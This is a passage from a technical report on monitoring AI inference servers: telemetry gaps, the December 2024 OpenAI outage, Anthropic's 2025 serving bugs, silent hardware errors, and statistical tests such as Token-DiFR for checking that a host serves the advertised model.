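An alarm set to go off at ten errors a minute does not go off when a server sends nothing, and a dashboard may keep showing the last good value. Each collector should send a regular signal that it is running, and the central system should raise an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive. The list of expected servers has to come from the inventory, because otherwise nobody would notice that a server has never reported.

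NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list several such problems. An early version showed GPUs as "up" despite error codes for two kinds of uncorrectable memory error. A hung driver could stop the agent from sending data just when an operator would need it. If one GPU on a multi-GPU machine was not visible, the agent could fail to send its initial information about any of them. NVIDIA fixed all of these problems and added a dedicated signal that the agent is running.

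People can also hide problems by muting alerts. In NVIDIA's *Settings*, a rule that mutes an alert always applies to the whole fleet and hides the alert from the dashboard. If an engineer with 1,000 servers mutes temperature alerts because one server has a faulty sensor, the dashboard also hides overheating alerts from the other 999.

When an edge device does not report, someone has usually switched it off. If 200 of 20,000 devices fail to report on a normal day, the developer should worry when 2,000 fail to report the day after an update, even though it cannot tell which of them are broken.

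A dishonest operator is harder to deal with. NVIDIA's agent lets the operator turn off individual components or omit events from reports, for legitimate reasons such as privacy. An operator could also replace a collector with a program that resends last week's healthy numbers. NVIDIA can sign an inventory report, but the signature only shows that NVIDIA issued it, and most of the report's contents still come from agents on the customer's machines. Signed evidence from the hardware can verify some facts about firmware, but not whether the queue was really empty.

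Independent measurements make lying harder. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the customer's own program can time how long it takes from sending a request to receiving the first part of the answer. If a hosting company reports half a second and its customers measure four seconds, the network is unlikely to explain the difference. This check does not work at the bank, where one organisation controls both the server and the programs that use it.

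Telemetry can also spread secrets. NVIDIA's agent needs a secret token to register with the central service. If an administrator types the token into the command, it appears in the server's list of running programs, so NVIDIA recommends reading it from a file. A log collector that records running programs would copy the token to the central store, where many more people may be able to read it. Secrets can also leak through prompts, since users paste passwords into them and some programs write failed requests to the error log in full. Collectors should remove secrets before data leaves the server. If a secret gets through, the operator has to replace it, because deleting the log line does not remove existing copies.

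### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new telemetry service introduced to improve reliability.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines, using a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work for users. The new service's configuration made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If that work grows in proportion to the number of machines, a cluster with 100 times as many machines sends 100 times as many requests, each taking 100 times as much work, so the load is 10,000 times greater. OpenAI had tested the service on a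 staging cluster the day before and seen no problem.

The control planes of most large clusters failed under the load. The data plane could largely run without them, but programs needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Each machine cached recent addresses, so everything seemed to work at first. The cached addresses expired over about 20 minutes, and this delay let the rollout continue before anyone saw its full effect.

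The rollout began at 2:51 p.m. Pacific time. Alerts went off at 3:13. At 3:16 customers began to notice problems and engineers identified the cause, but the rollout continued until 3:20. The engineers needed the control plane to remove the service, but it was too overloaded for them to access. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and added capacity to it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

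Before the rollout, OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service used, but not how much load it put on the control plane. NVIDIA gives the same kind of figures for its own agent, less than 500 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor. A developer also needs to measure the load an agent puts on shared systems, in a cluster as large as the largest one where the agent will run.

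OpenAI promised to roll out infrastructure changes in stages, monitor the health of both clusters and services, and give engineers an emergency way into the control plane. It also planned to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. Render, a cloud hosting company, had a similar incident one May, when a telemetry service overwhelmed Render's control plane. Render notes that such services tend to run one copy on every machine, so a small configuration mistake is repeated across all of them.

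## Detecting servers that give degraded answers

A server can answer quickly, report no errors and still be wrong, because the inference engine counts any complete answer as a success. The engine also does the same amount of work whether it picks a good token or a bad one, so a fault in token selection may not change the time to first token, the queue or the GPU's temperature.

Automatic scores for how well text reads are a poor substitute for checking whether it is right. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of whether coherence and stability scores would reveal drops in accuracy during long conversations. As the models failed, their replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so an alarm set to detect a drop in those scores would not have gone off.

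### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first was the routing error, which from 5 August sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that accepts texts of a million tokens. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, Google's service for renting out models.

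About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server pool. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

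The second fault was the misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It occurred on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, where an optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to a status notice that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog.

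The third fault was in the compiler for the TPUs. In December 2024, engineers found that the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. The servers calculated Claude's token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

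| Fault | Began | Fixed on Anthropic's own API | Fixed on Amazon Bedrock | Fixed on Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server pool | 5 August | From 4 September, complete by 16 September | By 18 September | By 16 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1: 28 August; Sonnet 4: 2 September | Did not occur | Did not occur |
| Dropped likeliest token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5: 4 September; Opus 3: 12 September; Sonnet 4: rolled back as a precaution | Did not occur | Did not occur |

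Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, speed measurements, spot checks and a trial on a small canary group of servers. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as one bad token, and still gives a correct answer.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not reported, so they lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. The symptoms differed by platform and model, which made the complaints look like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change. The list of affected models was also uncertain. A notice quoted by Willison (2025) included Sonnet 4 under the third fault,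 but Anthropic later wrote that it could not reproduce the fault on that model.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one piece of code. The criticism is partly fair for the compiler fault, because Anthropic's test case gave correct results on ordinary processors, and a unit test could have compared against those. But the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so a unit test might have missed it. No unit test of a model server would have found the routing error, because the servers were working as configured.

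### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the product and none in serving.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. A second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

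In all three cases the servers correctly processed the requests they received, so tests sent straight to the servers would have passed. The deletion bug was still detectable on the servers, because the conversations it altered no longer matched the text in their cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early. Engineers could have traced the bug to the change by looking for a drop in cache reuse just after 26 March.

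Testing failed in some of the same ways as in 2025. The word limits passed several weeks of internal tests, and a 3% drop showed up only in one evaluation from a broader set run during the investigation. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

This is the company's own account, and many users distrusted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had earlier implied that users were largely to blame, and that many users suspected it of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose. The outside measurements in her article do not settle whether Anthropic's account is correct. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's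 code, but a fault in either the product or the servers could have caused that. Willison (2026) also concludes that the models did not cause the decline, but he relies on Anthropic's explanation. Better evidence would come from anyone who sent the same prompts directly to the API, without Claude Code, before and during the decline.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose 0.8% of requests fail in an obvious way, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The chance that *n* independent random requests all look normal is 0.992ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 373, so 373 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 0.18%, Bedrock's peak for the routing fault, the same chance requires 1,663 requests.

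Suppose a fault lowers a server's accuracy on a benchmark from 80% to 79%. The developer gives *n* questions to the suspect server and *n* different ones to a healthy server. The gap between their scores varies by chance, with a standard error of √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / *n*). The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power) and accepts a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good servers. The one-point gap must then equal 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for *n* gives about 25,580 questions per server, or more than 51,000 in all.

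The first test needs far fewer requests because a healthy server almost never puts Thai characters in an English answer, so one instance is enough to reveal a fault. The second test needs many benchmark questions because a healthy server already gets 20% of them wrong, and an extra 1% is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Smaller faults widen the gap between the tests. If a visible fault becomes half as common, the first test needs about twice as many requests, but if the fall in accuracy is halved, the second needs about four times as many questions.

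This arithmetic helps explain why benchmarks can miss a routing error. Suppose, as an invented and rather drastic example, that servers in the wrong pool answered 40% of requests correctly instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests went to that pool, average accuracy would fall by 0.32 percentage points, and detecting the drop would take about 247,000 questions in each group. If 16% went there, accuracy would fall by 6.4 points, and detecting the drop would take about 680 questions in each group.

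The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both servers the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that counts only the questions on which one server is right and the other wrong. If 3% of questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by one point, but about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the drop under the same limits. The developer can also leave out questions whose result never changes. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result in all ten runs with some added randomness.

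A server's results can change without a fault. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run of a small Llama model, 1.3% of the questions changed between right and wrong. With a different engine, type of GPU or number of GPUs, 2.4% to 2.8% changed, but accuracy did not fall significantly. One 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of the results without a measurable loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. The developer therefore has to check whether more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

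### A testing procedure

The developer starts with a fixed set of probe prompts, test requests that it sends to live servers. Some should have a single right answer, and others should make faults visible, for example by asking for English text, code that has to run or a summary of a very long document. At least one should be a request that the safety filter has to block. The developer should run the set at ordinary temperatures as well as at zero, since a workaround like Anthropic's can fix a fault at one and leave it at the other.

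The next step is to send the prompts directly to servers of every hardware type in every region and keep each group's results separate, since a fleet-wide average can hide a fault in one group. OpenAI did this for each hardware type when users complained about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed. The prompts should also run at busy times, because some faults appear only at certain batch sizes. In the invented fleet, sending 20 prompts an hour to each of 1,000 servers means 480,000 prompts a day. At a disconnected site, the customer has to run the prompts and export the scores.

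The developer then compares the answers with those of a reference implementation, a trusted installation of the same model. It should use different hardware or a slower, exact calculation method, because two TPU servers with the same compiler fault could give the same wrong answer. Running the model in a second engine is also useful. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of a large Llama model in vLLM, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check of the same weights in another engine showed a much smaller loss, which pointed to a bug in vLLM.

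Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing words, because a probability can shift without changing the word the model picks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several replies and check whether the averages have moved further than chance would explain. Testing hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 using a set of 100 algebra questions.

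Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from outside for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. The test shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether answers got worse. It can also miss a fault that affects only later tokens. A developer can use this cheap test for routine monitoring and run the paired benchmark when it detects a change. The threshold has to be strict, since a 5% false-alarm rate on 1,000 healthy servers would produce about 50 false alarms per round. Chauvin and colleagues required a jump to at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

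Direct probes cannot find a routing error because they bypass the router, so the developer also needs to send tests continuously through the same path as customers' requests. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems for this reason. At one request a minute, 373 requests take a little over six hours. Each test should start a new conversation, because sticky routing could send all 373 messages in one conversation to the same server. Some tests should also go through the public version of each product to catch changes like those in Claude Code.

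Finally, engineers need to connect users' complaints with recent changes. This takes a single timeline of every change, even those that seem routine, and a record of which server and software version produced each reported answer. OpenAI added such a record to the feedback command in Codex so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware. Relying on feedback reports also eases the privacy problem, because the user chose to send the conversation. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day, according to Tibo. One bug they found made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn pieces of code on or off), which left fewer possible causes to check.

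If complaints rise after a change, the change may not be the cause. Engineers can test this by reversing the change on half of the affected servers and checking whether probe results improve only there.

### Silent hardware errors

A faulty chip can degrade a server's answers even when the software is correct. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that not every part of a chip has such protection, and that healthy machines can start to produce errors as they age. Servers therefore need checking after installation as well.

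The best figures on frequency come from training rather than serving. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. The system uses a lightweight check to find suspicious results and a second check to confirm them, and slows training by only 0.86%. If each of the invented fleet's 1,000 servers had eight GPUs, the fleet would run for about 70 million GPU-hours a year and, at the same rates, have 36 incidents and 26 faulty GPUs. This is a rough guide at best, since the workload is different and the system may have missed some errors.

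The engine's cache often holds a single copy of the results for text that many requests share, such as standing instructions, so one flipped bit there reaches every later request that reads that copy. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers flipped bits in such shared results. The share of changed answers that went from right to wrong was 2.3% for programming tasks, 6% for multiple-choice reasoning and 59% for short factual questions. At one bit position, 11 of 30 flips led the model to add a medical claim after a refusal that its instructions required. Probe prompts that cover only programming tasks would miss most of this harm.

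Errors in the weights last until the server reloads the weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compares one and two flipped bits in a single weight of Phi, a small Microsoft model. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 63.97% with one flipped bit and 61.92% with two. The two-bit case matters because error correction can often repair only a single flip. A hash of the weights file would not reveal either error, since only the copy in the GPU's memory has changed. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) locates such damage by comparing a model's outputs and internal values with those of a clean copy.

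In all of these serving experiments, the researchers caused the errors themselves. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of real defects, but it studied training. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training* calls the effect of such errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". It is still unknown how often defective chips spoil the answers users receive.

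### One bad machine or a bad release

The distribution of failures is usually the best clue to their cause.

| Where the failures occur | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One physical machine, several software versions | Faulty hardware | Run the same release on another machine |
| Every machine with the new release, starting as each one received it | Bad release | Put the old release back on a few machines |
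| One hardware type, one release | Compiler or driver fault | Run the same release on other hardware |
| Requests through the router, but not direct probes | Routing error | Check which pool handled the failed requests |
| One product, but not the API | Change in the product | Send the product's exact requests with and without the change |

A few user reports can be enough to identify a degraded server if each report records which server gave the answer. Suppose 1,000 servers share the traffic equally and five unrelated users report bad answers. If the bad answers had nothing to do with the server, the chance that at least two reports came from the same one would be about 1%. Repeated reports from one user don't count as separate evidence, because sticky routing may have sent that user to the same server each time.

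The patterns are harder to see when two faults overlap. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a database that ChatGPT searches for information. Engineers at OpenAI first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. After days of examining individual crashes, they wrote a program to classify every crash from the previous year and found two groups. One group occurred in many regions and came from an 18-year-old bug in a software library. The other was confined to one region, had a clear start date and never occurred on virtual machines that had been running for a long time. The crashes in this second group all came from one physical computer whose processor sometimes calculated wrongly.

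The fault had seemed to move around because the cloud company kept placing new virtual machines on that computer. A developer that sees only virtual machines can easily miss such a pattern. On a partner cloud like Bedrock, it would have to ask the cloud company to group failures by physical machine. Bronson and his colleagues could not reproduce the fault in several weeks of stress tests, yet the crashes stopped once the computer was out of service. An operator who returns a suspect server to work because it passed a test may therefore be returning a faulty one.

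## Checking from its outputs whether a server runs the right model

Companies that host an open model sell access to it under its original name, but customers cannot see which weights, format or settings produced the text they get back. A host saves money if it serves a smaller model or quantizes the weights further than it advertises, and it can also misconfigure the model without noticing. Developers have the same problem with servers that a cloud company or a customer operates. The server's answers may be the only evidence they can get without the operator's help.

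### Differences among hosts of Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, develops the Kimi models and publishes their weights. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users often reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to hosts that used the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then noticed a large gap between its own API's score and a third party's on another benchmark. It tested various hosts and found that such gaps were widespread.

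It responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a free set of tests that anyone can run against a host. A preliminary check covers the settings that Moonshot has fixed, such as a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. A correct host should reject every request to change them, accept every default and have no failed requests, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation of a testing tool that includes the check. The remaining tests each look for particular faults:

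| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reading text in images (five minutes) | A broken image pipeline |
| Questions about varied images | Faults in how the host prepares images |
| Competition mathematics with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | Wrong decisions to call a tool, or malformed calls |
| Programming tasks (not public) | Faults that build up over many steps |

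The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot publishes its own API's scores for comparison, including 98.4% on the mathematics test.

The tool-call test measures agreement with Moonshot's API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a version in which the tester replays 2,000 conversations and records whether the host's model calls a tool in each. Suppose Moonshot's API called a tool in 600 conversations, the host's model called one in 500, and 400 conversations were in both groups. The host's precision is 400/500 and its recall is 400/600. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 400 / (500 + 600), or 0.727. The rough pass mark is 0.73, so this host would narrowly fail.

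Hosts have differed widely on these tests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to Moonshot's API in 2025. Moonshot has since promised a public leaderboard, and some hosts publish their own results. Fireworks AI scored 95.0% on the mathematics test with Kimi K2.5 and measured 95.7% on the official API, according to a summary in Tabbit's *fireworks api deployment quality comparison*. Fireworks has an interest in a good result, but customers can repeat the test.

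Poor results do not mean that a host is cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one engineer ran an earlier version of the verifier on Kimi K2 in vLLM. On Moonshot's API, 4,000 requests had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. On vLLM, the official weights produced 218 valid calls. The engineer found three causes:

- The prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security, vLLM passes on only settings that a model's code declares by name. Kimi's code accepted this setting without declaring it, and vLLM silently dropped it.
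- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template then copied the list's code into the prompt as if someone had typed it.
- When earlier messages labelled tool calls in an unfamiliar style, the model sometimes imitated that style, and vLLM discarded the call because it could not read the label. Moonshot's API avoids this problem by relabelling old calls first.

After Moonshot corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. The F1 score was 0.836. In the table, 318 of 1,325 calls still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the offered tools, but Moonshot had not published it with the model, and vLLM did not have one. All these runs used official weights, so a hash of the weights would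 not have revealed any of the faults.

### Differences among hosts of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis then ran a set of competition mathematics questions 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the first results and an update from five days later. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* also gave each host an accuracy index, which combines three other benchmarks into a percentage of a trusted installation's score.

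| Host | Median mathematics score, 15 August 2025 | Same test, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 87% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 86% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 101% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 93% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Google Vertex | Not shown | 83.3% | 72% |
| Cloudflare | Not shown | Not shown | 70% |

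Microsoft explained that its first score was low because its servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. CompactifAI openly sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. The index has a margin of error, so Amazon's 101% does not mean that its servers are better than the trusted installation.

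Higher prices did not mean higher accuracy in 2026. CoreWeave was the cheapest host and scored 98%, while Cloudflare was the most expensive and scored lowest. DeepInfra's ordinary version of the model scored 97%, while its "Turbo" version, which was four times as fast, scored 84%. Artificial Analysis attributes low scores to quantization, default settings or other choices by the host, but the index cannot show which one is responsible.

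Even two installations run by the same person can differ. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b's results on security tests sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between a consumer GPU with one engine and a data-centre GPU with another. These problems also affect published research. In *why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI calls bugs and instability at API providers the biggest source of errors in evaluating models.

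### Why identical requests can produce different answers

Even an honest host usually fails the simplest check, which is to send it a prompt, run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and see whether the answers match. Above temperature zero, the engine picks tokens partly at random, and even at zero, rounding can change which token is most probable.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two fours and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change their results. An engine may change the order of its additions when it has more requests to process, and different GPUs also add in different orders. Some models are divided into parts called experts, and other users' requests can affect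 which expert processes a given token.

A model continues from the text it has already written, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one changed token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

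Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the engine add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. On identical hardware and software, a checker could then require identical answers. But hosts use many kinds of GPU and engine, so most checks have to tolerate small differences while detecting large ones.

### Comparing collections of answers

Model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, requires only the models' answers. The checker collects many answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted source, then measures how similar any two answers are, for instance by the share of positions where their characters match. If the host runs the right model, its answers should resemble the trusted ones as much as the trusted ones resemble each other.

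Suppose two trusted answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a trusted answer and a host's answer agree at only 25%. The test adds the two within-group averages and subtracts twice the between-group average, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the models are identical, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the checker can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a gap at least that large appears.

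A checker with its own copy of the model can use a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the checker takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from the local copy, then scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens. If the models are the same, the host's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over 1,000 prompts, about 100 of the host's scores should fall in the lowest tenth. Finding 300 there would be strong evidence that the models differ. The test takes a lot of compute because it needs so many local answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that it could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

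Both methods check whether the answers are statistically typical of the right model, and a dishonest host may be able to make answers from a model that is cheaper to run look typical. Karvonen and colleagues tried this against a simpler test, which measures the average improbability of the host's tokens under the local copy. They lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, and the test then did little better than guessing. They argue that other statistical tests share this weakness, but they did not try the attack on model equality testing or the rank-based test.

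### Deriving the Token-DiFR score

Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference) gives the host less freedom by making the random choices repeatable. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With the seed, the checker can work out which token the host should have picked.

At each step, the model gives every possible token a score called a logit. For example, if three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 57%, 35% and 8%. Many engines, including vLLM, pick a token by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. These random numbers, called Gumbel noise, come from a distribution that makes each token's chance of being chosen equal to its probability.

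Suppose the seed gives noise of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The engine multiplies the noise by the temperature, here 1, and adds it:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the host claims this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The checker expects the first token, because it has the highest total. The Token-DiFR score is the expected token's total minus the claimed token's total:

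score = (logit of expected token + temperature × its noise) − (logit of claimed token + temperature × its noise)

The score is zero if the host claims the first token, 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2 if it claims the second, and 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9 if it claims the third.

The score measures how far the host's logits must have differed from the checker's to produce the claimed token. Rounding could explain the second token if, for example, it lowered the first logit by a little over 0.1 and raised the second by the same amount, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 1.9. Without the seed, the checker would learn almost nothing from the second token, since an honest host picks it 35% of the time.

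Engines often exclude improbable tokens. If the host claims a token that the checker's settings exclude, its score would be infinite, so the checker caps scores. It then averages them over many tokens. If 980 of 1,000 tokens match and the other 20 score 0.2 each, the average is 0.004. To judge whether that is too high, the checker first measures the averages that trusted installations produce.

The checker gives the model the prompt followed by the host's whole answer, and the model calculates the logits for every position at once. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again. An early mismatch also does not invalidate the comparison of later tokens, because each logit depends on the text the host produced.

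### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, using 2,000 prompts. When the host was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then introduced faults and measured how well the average score separated faulty batches of tokens from fault-free ones.

They report the result as AUC, the area under a curve of detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was also the hardest to check:

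| Fault | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 1,000 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The 4-bit result (0.9993 before rounding) is impressive, since 300 tokens is only a paragraph or two. But AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that would raise far too many false alarms in a large fleet. On a stricter measure that covers only thresholds flagging at most 1% of honest batches, detection of 4-bit weights scored 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

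On the stricter measure, the temperature change was detected no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens. The change is small, and the honest group included servers with different types of GPU, whose ordinary rounding differences were large enough to hide it. When the checker used the same GPU type, engine and configuration as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The simpler test, which measures how improbable the tokens are, detected the change on mixed GPUs, so it makes sense to run both tests.

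The test's results depend heavily on which servers the checker counts as honest. Qwen3-30B-A3B with unmodified weights scored an average of 0.06 in Hugging Face's engine, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group in their main results because the differences seemed too large to accept as rounding. That choice is defensible, but a host that used Hugging Face's engine in good faith would fail the test.

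The researchers also simulated a bug somewhat like Anthropic's token-picking fault. In one version, 1% of the time, the engine ignored the logits and picked randomly between the two most probable tokens. Averaging the scores failed to detect this bug on the largest model, because most tokens were normal. Counting only the most extreme scores detected it almost perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

At that sample size, checking all 1,000 servers in the invented fleet once would take 10 million tokens, which would cost about $30 at $3 per million. The developer could retest any suspicious server before sending someone to look at it.

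Token-DiFR requires the checker to know exactly how the host picks tokens, and the customer to be able to set the seed for each request. Some hosts speed up their servers by using a small model to propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such servers but have not tested it, and it requires the host to record how it arrived at each token.

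At temperature zero the noise has no effect, so no seed is needed. In November 2025, the researchers used this to check five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, with about half a million tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the full model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit model, which is what SiliconFlow advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with different standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means that what the host runs differs from the reference, but it isn't necessarily worse.

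### Fingerprints of internal values

A damaged model often picks the same token as the original, so each token gives the checker little evidence. The numbers inside the model, called activations, change even when the token does not. If the host sends some of these activations with each answer, the checker can compare them with its own and needs far fewer tokens.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a random projection. The host and checker generate the same table of random weights from a shared seed. Each uses the table to combine thousands of its own activations into a few numbers, perhaps eight, and the checker measures the distance between the two lists. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances,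 so activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression.

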